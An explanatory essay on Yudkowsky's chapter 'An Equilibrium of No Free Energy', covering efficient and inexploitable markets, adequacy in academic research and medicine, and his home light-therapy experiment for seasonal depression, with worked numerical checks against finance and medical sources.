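# Yudkowsky's "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy": efficient, inexploitable and adequate systems, and how to tell whether an opportunity is neglected

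## Efficient prices, and markets that are wrong but cannot be exploited

"An Equilibrium of No Free Energy" is the second chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a short book by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It asks when a person should expect to do something unusually well, such as finding a profitable idea for a company that nobody has started or a treatment that doctors do not use. To answer this, Yudkowsky distinguishes three concepts that people tend to confuse: efficient prices, inexploitable systems and adequate systems. An adequate system is roughly one that takes the obvious chances to turn one resource into another, such as money into years of healthy life. He starts with the prices of financial assets, where economists have already developed most of the ideas.

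The book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, contrasts two approaches to the question. The first is modesty, Yudkowsky's name for the view that people should rarely trust their own reasoning over that of experts or the average person. He defends the second, which is to examine incentives by asking who else wants the thing, whether they could get it, and what they would gain. He retells an old joke in which an economist sees a $20 bill on the street and decides that it must be fake, since otherwise someone would have taken it. Five of the twenty young people Yudkowsky asked said they had found such a bill. So a bill on a quiet street is worth picking up, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people who would want it have walked past.

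### When a price is efficient

Shares in large companies are the argument's main example of a market where easy gains have already been taken. *Inadequacy and Modesty* describes firms that hire people with physics doctorates, pay them for beating a benchmark and give them computing clusters and decades of data. Anyone who spots a systematic error of 1% can make a fortune by trading on it, and those trades, which nobody can veto, remove the error. Yudkowsky limits the claim to short-term prices of heavily traded shares relative to one another. He notes that economists still debate whether shares as a whole are sensibly priced against bonds.

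Yudkowsky calls a price efficient when you cannot predict its average future change from anything you know. *A Simple Counter Example to the Random Walk Theory* (Miller, 1979) gives the standard reason to expect this of stock exchange prices. Speculators who foresee a rise buy beforehand, and those who foresee a fall sell short, which means selling a borrowed asset in order to buy it back later at a lower price. Their trades make the foreseen change happen at once.

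A price can be efficient in this sense and still be very wrong. Yudkowsky compares it to a superintelligent machine's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. You would expect the estimate to be off by some amount, but it would be odd to predict that it will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are light and the machine may have overlooked that. The machine has already taken into account any reason you can think of, so you cannot say whether its estimate will be too high or too low on average.

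This claim is about the average change in price. Take a share that has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of staying where it is. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0. A rise is more likely than a fall, and you may know that news is due tomorrow, but neither fact helps a buyer or a short-seller make money on average. For the same reason, a jump in price when news arrives doesn't show that the earlier price was inefficient. Prices in a prediction market (an exchange where people bet on events by trading contracts) should move when a new poll contains information, but Yudkowsky recalls a magazine article that mocked one such market because its prices moved with each new poll.

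Whether a price is efficient also depends on who is trying to predict it. Corporate insiders may be able to predict a share's average price change from information that isn't public, and a superintelligence might be able to do so from public data. The same price can still be efficient relative to an amateur investor. Yudkowsky suggests that "relative efficiency" might have been a better name.

Economists add a qualification about risk. Most people dislike it, so investors will hold risky assets such as shares only if they expect to earn something for bearing it. Miller allows for this by exempting from the standard argument a steady upward drift at roughly the risk-adjusted rate of return. A $100 share that everyone expects to trade at $106 in a year may therefore be efficiently priced, if 6% is the going reward for bearing that much risk. Strictly, then, efficiency means that you can't predict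 the return beyond this reward. The reward is negligible over a few days but makes up most of what a shareholder earns over ten years.

A deeper difficulty concerns the professionals whose trading makes prices efficient. If prices already reflected everything, these people would earn nothing for their research and would stop doing it. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), turned this into a model. The return on a risky asset has two parts, one that a trader can learn in advance by paying a cost *c* and one that nobody can learn. Traders who do not pay watch the price and try to infer from it what the others have found out. They succeed only partly, because random changes in the supply of the asset move the price too. Each additional trader who pays makes the price more revealing, and this shrinks the advantage of having paid. The market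 settles where paying and not paying leave a trader equally well off. At that point

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the learnable part of the return, *a* measures the traders' aversion to risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. With *ac* = 0.05 and *n* = 1, the right-hand side comes to about 0.105, so the price falls short of full information by roughly a tenth. The shortfall vanishes only if information is free. The amount of random noise does not appear in the formula at all, since more noise simply draws in more paying traders until the price is as informative as before. Remove the noise completely, though, and the model breaks down. The price then gives everything away, so nobody pays; with nobody paying, the price contains nothing, and it becomes worthwhile for someone to pay.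 The authors call what remains an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium".

This weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than the title of their paper suggests. He himself says in *Inadequacy and Modesty* that a liquid market should be just exploitable enough to pay competent professionals what they could earn elsewhere. The remaining mispricing compensates them for costly work, so someone who has not done that work should not expect to profit from it.

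### Wrong prices that nobody can profit from

Some prices change in ways an outsider can foresee. Yudkowsky's example is Color Labs, a startup that let people share photographs with others nearby. It raised $41 million, including $20 million from Sequoia Capital, a prestigious venture capital firm. Commenters on the programmers' forum Hacker News predicted almost unanimously that it would fail. It did, and Apple paid $7 million for its team of twenty. The commenters could not profit from their correct prediction, because nobody can sell startup shares short.

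One failure is weak evidence that Sequoia overpaid. A stake with a one-in-twenty chance of returning fifty times its cost is a bargain, even though it will usually end as Color Labs did. To show that outsiders can spot overpriced startups, we would need their record over many companies, including the silly-sounding ones that succeeded. But the case does illustrate why a wrong price can persist. Even if the commenters had known for certain that the price was too high, they could not have made money from that knowledge, so it could not have brought the price down.

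Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable. The term is always relative to a resource, in this case money. A system is inexploitable if you cannot knowingly get much more of that resource than the other competitors do. "Knowingly" excludes luck, and "much more" allows for a professional's wage. Systems tend to become inexploitable when many capable people are trying hard to get the same resource and have options at least as good as yours. Yudkowsky borrows the term "free energy" from physics to describe a reward that some competitor wants and could collect at once. When many competitors are looking for such rewards, none goes uncollected for long. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no participant can gain by changing only their own behavior.

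In an efficient market, every predictable price change is free energy, meaning that someone can profit from it, so none survive. In a market that is inexploitable but not efficient, some price changes can stay predictable for years because nobody has a way to profit from them.

Yudkowsky uses an imaginary town, Boomville, to show how a market can be wrong but impossible to exploit. The town has 100,000 houses, of which 10,000 have come up for sale in the past year or so. About 20,000 optimists believe that prices there can only go up. Another 10,000 rational hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse and bring house prices down. The optimists bid against one another until half of them drop out, while the skeptics can only decline to buy.

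Suppose the most that each optimist would pay for a house is spread evenly between $300,000 and $500,000, and every skeptic values a house at $250,000. If 10,000 houses are for sale, the price settles at $400,000, where exactly 10,000 optimists are still willing to buy. The skeptics' opinion doesn't affect this price, even if there are a million of them. Now suppose skeptics could borrow houses and sell them. If they sold 10,000, supply would double to 20,000, every optimist would get a house, and the price would fall to $300,000. Further short sales would push the price toward $250,000.

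Underpricing is easier to correct than overpricing. If an owner in Boomville underprices a house at $200,000, a single well-informed buyer with the money can remove the bargain by buying it. Correcting an overpriced house would require a short sale, which nobody can make. Yudkowsky concludes that a frothy housing market contains many overpriced houses and few underpriced ones, so careless buyers can easily lose money there and even clever ones will find it hard to profit. A buyer without special expertise still has good reason to check whether the price seems sensible. Someone who already owns a house in Boomville can profit from the overpricing by selling it.

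The finance literature supports this mechanism and described it long before Yudkowsky did. Lamont, in *Short Sale Constraints and Overpricing*, credits Edward Miller with arguing in 1977 that obstacles to short-selling keep negative opinions out of stock prices. In Lamont's example, a share worth $100 that costs $1 to short can trade at $101. If the $1 is due every day the short position stays open, shorting becomes a bet that the share will fall by more than $1 a day, and the price can rise far above $100. Lamont reports that shares which are hard to short do tend to have low returns afterwards, but warns that much of the evidence is circumstantial because researchers can seldom observe how hard a given share was to short.

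Someone also has to be willing to buy at the inflated price. In Yudkowsky's account these buyers are fools, but they don't have to be. Lamont gives an example based on a 1978 model by Harrison and Kreps. Two groups of investors agree that a stock index is worth 2,000, because it will end at either 3,000 or 1,000 with equal odds. They disagree only about timing. Group A expects the decisive news at an intermediate date, and group B does not. If the news A is waiting for is good, A will then value the index at 3,000. If it is bad, B will still value the index at 2,000. Without short sales, the more optimistic group sets the price, so the price at the intermediate date will be 3,000 or 2,000, which averages 2,500. Both groups will therefore pay 2,500 today, even though they know the index is overpriced, because each plans to sell to the other.

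Yudkowsky cites one figure that deserves suspicion by his own standards. In a footnote, he reports a finding by Drechsler and Drechsler that a broad market fund holding only easily shorted assets would have returned 5% more than ordinary index funds, and he adds that he knows of no fund that does this. If the figure means five percentage points a year in a fund weighted by market value, the excluded shares must have done very badly. If they made up a tenth of the market, they would have had to trail the rest by fifty points a year. The extra return would also be a plain case of free energy, since investors can avoid a share without selling it short. An investor who believes in inexploitable markets should doubt the figure before concluding that the whole fund industry has overlooked the opportunity.

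### The PredictIt case

During the 2016 presidential campaign, the odds of Hillary Clinton winning differed between two prediction markets. On PredictIt, a contract that would pay a dollar if she won cost 60 cents. PredictIt was then the only prediction market legally open to US citizens, and only they could use it. On Betfair, a larger international market, the odds implied an 80% chance. Yudkowsky looked into buying on PredictIt and found a 10% fee on profits, a 5% fee on withdrawals and a limit of $850 per contract. He would also owe 28% federal and 9.3% state income tax on any gain. He concluded that his expected return was not much more than $30.

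He does not show his working, and the answer depends heavily on the tax rules one assumes. At 60 cents, $850 buys about 1,417 contracts. If Clinton wins they pay $1,417, a profit of $567. The profit fee takes $57 and the withdrawal fee $68, which leaves $1,292. If she loses, the whole stake is gone. Taking Betfair's 80% as the true probability gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected gain on $850 |
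|---|---|
| No fees and no tax | $283 |
| Both fees, no tax | $184 |
| Both fees, 37.3% tax, losses deductible from other winnings | $115 |
| Both fees, 37.3% tax, losses not deductible | $52 |
| As above, and the withdrawal fee not deductible either | $31 |

The last row matches Yudkowsky's figure, so he may have reasoned that way. In each of the taxed rows, the bettor also accepts a one-in-five chance of losing $850. Clinton lost the election, so the bet would have lost too, but one result isn't enough to determine whether 60% or 80% was the better estimate.

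The fees, taxes and cap deter bettors in different ways. For a bettor who pays the fees but no tax, a contract at 60 cents is worth buying only if the true chance exceeds about 66%. A tax on net gains does not change that threshold, because it takes only part of any profit. A tax on winnings with no deduction for losses raises it to about 75%. Bettors taxed this way who put Clinton's chance between 60% and 75% therefore could not expect to profit by correcting a price of 60 cents. Those who put it at 80% could still expect a return of about 6% of the stake, on the assumption behind the $52 figure. With $8.5 million to invest, that would have been half a million dollars, and someone would have gone after it. The cap reduced it to $52, which few people would consider good pay for the paperwork and the risk.

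Buying Clinton at 60 cents on PredictIt and Donald Trump at 20 cents on Betfair would have cost 80 cents and paid a dollar whichever of them won, a 25% return that required no opinion about the election. But Betfair was closed to US citizens and PredictIt to everyone else, so no one could lawfully hold both bets. Yudkowsky argues that without these rules other people would have made the trade first and the two markets' prices would have matched, so a reader who blames the rules for missing out on the money has not yet absorbed the idea.

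*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines what happens when a single asset has two prices and professionals are free to trade on the difference. Its example is a contract on German government bonds that sells for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London and sells in Frankfurt, putting down 6,500 marks in deposits. If both prices move to 242,500, the trader makes 2,500 marks on each exchange. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the trader must put up another 5,000 marks to keep the position open. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though the reasoning behind it was correct and the wider gap now offers a larger profit.

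Most such traders also manage money for clients who cannot judge the strategy and see only the losses. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, clients add or withdraw money based on past returns, and the strength of their reaction can vary. If a fully invested fund of $100 million loses 10%, clients who refuse to top it up leave it with $90 million, while clients who react twice as strongly withdraw another $10 million, leaving $80 million. The fund shrinks just when the mispricing it bets against has grown. Its managers know this, so they bet less against the mispricing from the start.

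Their model also bears on Boomville, because the asset in the model is priced too low. Pessimistic traders have pushed the price below the asset's value, and informed buyers do not have enough capital to correct it. Yudkowsky's asymmetry, in which overpricing lasts and underpricing does not, thus assumes that informed buyers have enough money. That is reasonable for a single house among a hundred thousand rational investors. But in a panic, when everyone who understands an asset is short of cash at the same moment, an underpriced asset can stay underpriced and get even cheaper.

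### Whether the idea already had a name

Yudkowsky says that the idea of an inefficient yet inexploitable market is not new, but that he knows of no standard term for it. Rubinstein (2000), in *Rational Markets*, calls markets "minimally rational" when prices are not set as if all investors were rational, but rational investors still cannot earn abnormal profits. One of his examples is an overpriced stock with significant obstacles to short-selling, which is the same kind of case as Boomville. Miller (1987), in *Bounded efficient markets*, offered another possible term. Neither term became as widely used as "efficient market".

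Part of the reason may be that many economists stretch the word "efficient" to cover markets that are wrong but cannot be exploited. Lamont quotes a definition from Eugene Fama, the economist most closely associated with the efficient-market hypothesis, under which a market is efficient as long as prices differ from the ideal by no more than the costs of information and trading. By that standard, the PredictIt price was arguably efficient. A market that is inefficient in Yudkowsky's sense can therefore count as efficient in a finance textbook.

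Thaler divides market efficiency into two claims, according to Knowledge at Wharton. "No Free Lunch" holds that prices are unpredictable and that making money is therefore hard, which he accepted as largely true. "The Price Is Right" holds that prices reflect the intrinsic value of the asset. The division lets Thaler concede that investors cannot beat the market while denying that its prices are rational. But his first claim ties the difficulty of making money to unpredictable prices, whereas in Boomville house prices are predictable and there is still no easy way to profit from them.

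Rubinstein's minimally rational markets and Thaler's "no free lunch" both concern money. Yudkowsky extends inexploitability to anything that enough capable people compete for, including citations, prestige and the attention of billionaires. A system may be inexploitable in one of these while offering easy gains in something that few people pursue.

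## Adequacy, and how a fully competitive system can fail at its task

Reasoning about $20 bills can lead to false conclusions, as the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander shows in *Book Review*. He applies it to the claim that science is badly run. If that were true, anyone with a little money could set up a better-run rival, collect more patents and Nobel Prizes than everyone else, and become so rich and famous that other scientists would copy them. Nobody has done this, so science must be well run. The same argument seems to prove that American health care isn't overpriced and that American cities have the best mass transit they could afford. Yudkowsky's third concept, adequacy, helps explain the error.

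Inexploitability is measured in one unit, such as dollars, and compares you with other competitors. Adequacy compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve, using two units and an exchange rate between them. In Yudkowsky's first example, the units are lives and money. If people have already taken every obvious chance to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, or $10 a life, he calls that part of society adequate at that rate, and if there is a convincing case that such chances remain, he calls it inadequate. He also mentions treatments per hour of research and QALYs per dollar. A QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, is a year of life weighted by health, so two years at half of full health count as one.

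Whether a system is adequate depends on the rate, such as dollars per life saved. If a health system has used every chance to save a life for $10 but left thousands of chances to save one for $1,000, it is adequate at $10 per life but not at $1,000.

Yudkowsky later defines inadequacy more fully. A system is inadequate when its members could follow strategies that would convert one thing into the other at some desired rate, but the strategies they actually follow achieve less. He is most interested in cases where many members would prefer the better rate but something about the system prevents it. This condition helps to set aside cases like one raised by a commenter on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky posted the chapter, who pointed out that every murderer passes up a chance to save a life for free. The murderer doesn't want to save that life. It is more puzzling when doctors who want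 their patients to recover keep using an inferior treatment.

### A model of academic research

To show how this can happen, Yudkowsky imagines an academic field with only researchers and funders. A project goes ahead only if one researcher and one funder agree to it.

The researchers want publications that others will cite, because these lead to tenure. Yudkowsky supposes that they are "collectively opportunistic" at two citations per workday, meaning that someone in the field is virtually certain to take any clearly visible project that offers citations at that rate, such as 80 for 40 days of work. Most research yields far fewer. Yudkowsky suggests an average of perhaps 10 citations per year of 250 workdays, or 0.04 a day, which is a fiftieth of the threshold.

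Suppose first that the funders are entirely benevolent and collectively opportunistic at one QALY per $100. Every visible project that meets both thresholds then goes ahead. But a project that would produce 1,000 QALYs per dollar, 100,000 times what the funders require, may not be done because it would bring too few citations.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of inadequacy fragile. One researcher who cares about QALYs and will accept fewer citations can take the neglected project, and the funders will pay for it. The field is then adequate at 1,000 QALYs per dollar. A second such researcher can take the next-best project, at 500 QALYs per dollar, and the field becomes adequate at 500. If each further project were worth half as much as the one before, seventeen altruistic researchers could complete everything the funders were willing to pay for.

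Yudkowsky's claim that nobody will work on a project that doesn't produce enough citations needs an extra assumption. His threshold only guarantees that projects above it go ahead. Some projects below it go ahead too, since by his own account many researchers spend a year on a paper that ends up with three citations. His claim holds for projects that offer researchers less than their other options do.

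Now suppose the funders want prestige, which Yudkowsky measures in microHawkings. One microHawking is a millionth of the prestige of one association with the physicist Stephen Hawking. He makes the funders collectively opportunistic at 20 microHawkings per dollar, so one of them will always pay $50,000 to be associated with Hawking. If a project would produce 100 QALYs per dollar but few citations and little prestige, an altruistic researcher who wants to do it probably can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder probably can't find a qualified researcher.

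The projects in this table are invented. The gene study produces one QALY per $10,000 and the others produce 100 QALYs per dollar. The last four columns show whether each project goes ahead, assuming that altruists know about each other and have enough time or money for every project open to them.

| Invented project | Citations per workday | MicroHawkings per dollar | No altruists | Altruistic researcher only | Altruistic funder only | Both |
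|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene study at a famous laboratory | 3 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vaccine trial with a celebrity patron | 0.01 | 30 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reanalysis of results from a common operation | 3 | 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dosage study of a cheap old drug | 0.01 | 1 | No | No | No | Yes |

The neglect of the dosage study is much more stable than that of the vaccine trial or the reanalysis, because the dosage study needs both kinds of altruist at once, while each of the others needs only one altruist of the right kind.

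Yudkowsky takes the prestige motive from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *More Academic Prestige Futures* that the governments, companies and philanthropists who fund academia mainly want "prestige by association with credentialed impressiveness". Yudkowsky says he only assumes this for the sake of the example, though one LessWrong commenter complained that he soon writes as if it were established. The model doesn't depend on prestige. It would give the same result if funders mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, as long as safe projects were often not the ones that did most for health.

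There is some evidence that funding constraints keep scientists from work they would rather do. *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports a survey of scientists who had received money from Fast Grants, a program that made quick grants for research on Covid-19. In the survey, 78% said they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. The answers don't show whether the new research would benefit health more. They also fit the model's second obstacle better than its first, because scientists held back only by the pursuit of citations wouldn't expect to change course once they could spend their money freely.

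### When the two altruists can meet

Yudkowsky admits that his argument is incomplete. Stock markets match buyers with sellers far better than academia matches researchers with funders, so even a project that meets both thresholds may not go ahead. He says nobody has put as much effort into academic matching as the dating site OkCupid has into its software.

Poor matching matters even more for the altruists, since the dosage study goes ahead only if an altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder find each other. If one funder in a hundred is altruistic, a researcher who approaches funders at random will need about a hundred attempts on average. This would take more than eight years at a month per application, but a few months at a day per application. An altruistic funder could shorten the search further by announcing what it wants to pay for. The dosage study therefore stays neglected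 only while such searches are slow or expensive.

An announcement would also attract researchers who have merely learned to talk about QALYs. Yudkowsky's next chapter discusses a similar problem with public appeals for attention, which he compares to selling used cars. An honest seller knows that the car is sound but can't easily prove it to the buyer. An altruistic funder therefore needs a way to judge applicants in addition to good intentions.

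Some researchers and funders do find each other. *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, gives the example of Yudkowsky's own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Individual donors support it, so its staff can work on long projects without publishing constantly. In exchange, they don't compete for space in the best journals. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson accepts that individuals can often beat the experts by acting directly and avoiding broken institutions, but he argues that this advantage shouldn't help much when they must act through institutions themselves. The institute's example shows that altruistic donors and researchers can get a project started, but Yudkowsky would have to compare results to show that the arrangement works better than academia.

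Many improvements also need more than two parties to cooperate. If each party has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of being willing, two will agree once in 10,000 cases and four once in 100 million. Yudkowsky's main medical example is a soybean-oil-based intravenous formula for infants that he blames for liver damage and deaths. He argues that a large study favoring a fish-oil alternative would not have been enough to replace it. Doctors might not have heard about the results, and US regulators had not approved the alternative for general use.

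### The Free Energy Fallacy

People often mistakenly conclude from a system's failure that they could easily beat it, which Yudkowsky calls the Free Energy Fallacy. He illustrates it with an institution that is supposed to cook omelettes but makes terrible ones. A talented cook decides to take over by making better omelettes, but the people inside are already competing as hard as they can for other things. Researchers have no time for the cook's idea because they spend all their working hours trying to get into prestigious journals. Editors receive too many papers and favor authors from famous institutions. Funders have thousands of applicants to choose from and could ruin their careers by backing the wrong one. Better omelettes might help someone who is already doing everything else right.

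The competition takes up a lot of researchers' time, though the claim that they have none to spare is an exaggeration. In *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, 57% of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications.

The argument that science must be well run relies on the same fallacy, because it assumes that a better-run rival would become rich and famous. If journals and funders mostly reward something other than good science, the rival could do better science and still run out of money. A LessWrong commenter makes the same point about charities. Someone who founds an unusually cost-effective charity should not expect it to raise more money than other charities. If it does five times as much good per dollar but raises a tenth as much money, it does half as much good as an ordinary charity.

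According to Yudkowsky, very large gains usually remain untaken for one of two reasons. Either at least two parts of a system are broken at once, so nobody can fix the system alone, or nobody else is allowed to overrule a central decision-maker, such as the European Central Bank.

Alexander shows how such a decision-maker can go wrong, using invented payoffs for a central banker. Tight money, the respectable policy, earns the banker 10 points if the economy booms and none if it collapses. Loose money also earns 10 points in a boom, but loses 10 in a collapse because everyone will blame the banker. Suppose the banker thinks that loose money has a 55% chance of producing a boom and tight money only a 20% chance. Loose money is then worth 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 10 = 1 point, and tight money is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. The banker will choose tight money unless the chance of a boom under loose money exceeds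 60%. Outsiders may see the mistake, as Yudkowsky believes he did with the Bank of Japan, but they can't make the decision.

### Stubborn officials, reckless founders and imagined societies

Many failures may have a simpler explanation. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that about two thirds of his struggles with bureaucracies ended at an "empty skull", meaning one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. In a later post, *On blankfaces*, he distinguishes such people from officials who agree that a rule makes no sense but have no power to change it.

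One commenter on the review replied that the book is mainly about systems that produce knowledge, where individuals are seldom the bottleneck. A researcher rejected by one funder can apply to another. This answers only part of the objection, because the book also discusses central banks and drug regulators. Another commenter doubted that the officials could have helped without being worse off, since any effort would leave them worse off if they had nothing to gain. Aaronson's figure is also a rough recollection, and he may not have known what would happen to an official who made an exception.

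Even so, one of Yudkowsky's own rules supports the objection. He warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that a limited amount of dysfunction is enough to explain any given failure. For example, some parents drove for hours every month to get the fish-oil formula, so parental indifference doesn't explain why infants were dying. By the same rule, if one stubborn official fully accounts for a failure, there is no need to add a Nash equilibrium to the explanation. The remedy also differs, because one official is easier to replace or avoid than a whole set of incentives. But if nobody has the power to overrule the official, he or she is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's central decision-maker.

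Other LessWrong commenters mention founders who start companies despite poor odds. The rocket company SpaceX succeeded against established competitors, but it needed a lot of capital and nearly went bankrupt. One commenter suggests that starting a company has become so glamorous that some people would try even with a 1% chance of success. If a hundred founders each had an independent 1% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A system can therefore be likely to change even when trying to change it is a bad bet for each individual.

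This is compatible with inexploitability, which concerns what people can knowingly gain. But it suggests that some inadequate systems won't last, especially where success would make someone rich or famous. SpaceX, for example, could make money by selling cheaper launches. The dosage study in the table would bring its author little money or fame even if it succeeded, so it is unlikely to attract many gamblers.

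Another LessWrong commenter objects to "civilizational inadequacy", Yudkowsky's phrase elsewhere in the book for failures of whole societies. The commenter argues that any society will look inadequate beside an imaginary one whose members have 40 more IQ points, which will itself look inadequate beside a still cleverer one. Economists use the term "nirvana fallacy", which goes back to Harold Demsetz in 1969, for the similar mistake of judging real institutions against ideal ones that nobody could create.

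The chapter's definition of adequacy avoids most of this problem because it specifies a rate and considers only strategies you are competent to think of and carry out. It is less clear about the expense and drawbacks of changing the system. The same commenter observes that a society could prevent more murders through pervasive surveillance and much heavier policing, but few people would accept those measures. The rate should account for such drawbacks as well as the expense. If a treatment would save 1,000 lives at $10 each, but only after a $5 million campaign to change the law, the full cost is $5,010 per life.

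### How adequacy differs from market failure

Hanson recommends the book's account of broken institutions but doubts that it contains anything "especially original". In *Why Be Contrarian?*, he attributes the failures it describes to agency costs and other market failures, both familiar to economists. Agency costs arise when people act on behalf of others whose interests they don't fully share. Alexander sees a mixture of orthodox economics and original concepts.

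Yudkowsky had wondered whether economists already had a standard theory of adequacy. He reasoned that if they did, Hanson would have cited it, or one of the many economists who read Hanson's blog would have told him about it. Yudkowsky points out that this is itself an argument from adequacy, since it assumes that economists are good at passing on useful ideas. Hanson's review suggests that more of the theory already existed than Yudkowsky had inferred. Economists call the way institutions come to depend on one another "institutional complementarity", and they use it to explain why such institutions resist change.

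Inadequacy is still not quite the same as inefficiency. Outside finance, economists usually call an outcome inefficient if some change would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Moving money from the gene study to the dosage study would help many patients, but the funder would lose prestige and the researcher would lose citations. The field could therefore be inadequate at producing QALYs and still count as efficient, unless the patients could compensate the funder and the researcher. Yudkowsky blurs the difference in his next chapter, where he describes an inadequate equilibrium as one that is worse for everyone than another stable state.

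The chapter's main contribution is to consider adequacy and inexploitability together. A theory of market failure can explain why academia produces too few QALYs per dollar. Yudkowsky also asks what one person can do about it, and his answer depends on what that person needs from the system. Anyone who needs grants or journal space must compete with everyone else who wants them, but someone can try brighter lights at home to treat one person's winter depression without needing either.

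## Judging whether an opportunity is neglected and whether you can take it

The person with winter depression was Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, who had seasonal affective disorder (SAD), a depression that returns at the same time each year, usually in winter. The standard treatment, sitting in front of a 10,000-lux light box for 30 minutes a day, had not worked for her. Lux measures how much light reaches a surface. According to David Chapman's *MORE LUX*, a post on the website Meaningness, the noon sun in summer provides about 100,000 lux and an overcast winter day about 2,000.

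Yudkowsky wondered whether she simply needed more light. He searched Google for anyone who had tried this, tried different search terms, and found nothing. So he strung about 130 LED bulbs around their two-bedroom apartment, which brought it to roughly 2,000 lux. She kept them on until nine in the evening, according to Arbital's *How to build your own Lumenator*, a guide to copying the setup. Yudkowsky reports that the lights mostly cured her and cost less than sending her to Chile for four months.

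### Why nobody was selling it

Yudkowsky gives the argument a skeptic could have used to talk him out of trying more light as a treatment for seasonal affective disorder (SAD). About 7% of people have severe SAD, and light boxes help about half of those tested. If more light worked for the others, it would help around 3% of Americans, or 9 million people, at about $1,000 each. Many of them could afford that, and anyone who proved that it worked could start a company. The skeptic would conclude that the treatment probably doesn't work, because a market worth up to $9 billion should have attracted someone already.

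The 7% is too high. *Phototherapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (White, 2025) puts the share of Americans with SAD at 0.5% to 2.4%. If light boxes fail half of them, that leaves 0.8 to 3.9 million people and a market of $0.8 to $3.9 billion. These numbers weaken the skeptic's argument, but a billion-dollar market should still attract someone.

Yudkowsky replies that someone could exploit the system to find a better treatment for one person, but not to gain money or fame. Huge numbers of people plan their careers around money and fame, so one bright idea shouldn't be enough to win an unusual amount of either. Hardly anyone plans a career around inventing alternatives to the light box. Researchers would gladly cure SAD if it took only the push of a button, but few would give up income or publications for it, and most are too busy to notice that they have the choice. Only Yudkowsky was working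 on his wife's case.

LED bulbs are an ordinary product, so a company that paid for a clinical trial would have to share the new demand with every other manufacturer. The skeptic also overlooks this in assuming that whoever proved the treatment would collect the reward. A couple who experiment at home get the whole benefit themselves.

Brighter, a San Francisco company, eventually tried to sell the idea by crowdfunding a 50,000-lumen floor lamp on Indiegogo. (A 60-watt-equivalent bulb emits about 800 lumens.) The campaign had raised $355,705 from 350 backers by March 2025 and later reached $381,284 from 370. That is about $1,030 per backer, close to Yudkowsky's guess at the price. The company may have sold more lamps elsewhere, but 370 backers are fewer than one in 2,000 of even the smallest estimate of the market, and the money also has to cover the cost of making the lamps. So far, the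 result looks closer to Yudkowsky's prediction than to the skeptic's billions.

### What his search missed

Swedish clinics had been treating SAD with brightly lit rooms since the 1980s. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011) describes rooms of about 1,500 to 6,000 lux where patients spend the morning session reading, writing or talking. In a survey, 39 of the 99 Swedish psychiatric departments that responded offered the treatment. Researchers published trials of it in 1993 and 1995.

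A later trial randomly assigned patients to a light room or to a three-week waiting list. Rastad, Wetterberg and Martin (2017) report in *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment* that 54% of those in the light room improved by at least half, while nobody on the waiting list did. People on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so expectation may explain part of the difference. Sweden had not approved light therapy as an evidence-based treatment, and patients told the researchers they feared losing it because clinics had been closing their light rooms.

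Chapman had also written about much brighter lights before Yudkowsky's book came out. He built a 30,000-lumen desk lamp in 2015. The next year he hung up three off-road light bars, which cost about $215 in total, and estimated that they gave him 25,000 lux. He found them "highly, but not fully, effective" and added that he might be fooling himself. Yudkowsky doesn't date his search, so he may have looked before Chapman's posts appeared, but the light rooms were much older.

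Still, none of this was quite what Yudkowsky tried. Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg define a dose of light as its intensity multiplied by its duration, and on that measure his apartment was far ahead:

| Treatment | Lux | Hours a day | Lux-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard light box | 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Light room at a Stockholm clinic | 1,500 | 2 | 3,000 |
| Yudkowsky's apartment, if the lights were on for 12 hours | 2,000 | 12 | 24,000 |

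Twelve hours of moderate light may not have the same effect as a short burst of strong light, so these totals are only a rough guide. They also assume that the light box is as bright as its label states. Chapman says most boxes provide only about 2,000 lux at a realistic distance. If that was true of Brienne Yudkowsky's, she may have been getting about 1,000 lux-hours a day, and the treatment may have failed because the dose was weak rather than because light boxes can't help her depression.

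### What a failed search is worth

The more likely you were to find something if an idea worked, the more an empty search should lower your confidence in it. Suppose you give a treatment a 40% chance of working, and that if it doesn't work, you have a 90% chance of finding nothing, since few people write about treatments that fail. If people publicize good treatments so reliably that a search misses only 5% of them, finding nothing lowers the chance that yours works to about 4%. If a search misses half of them, the chance falls only to 27%.

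Suppose a cure is worth $10,000 to the patient and the bulbs cost $1,000. If the chance of a cure is 27%, the experiment is worth $2,700 on average, enough to justify buying the bulbs, but if the chance is 4%, it is worth only about $400. The numbers are invented, but they show why Yudkowsky's view of medical research mattered so much to his decision. He went ahead because he didn't trust researchers to have tested the idea, or to have spread the news if they had.

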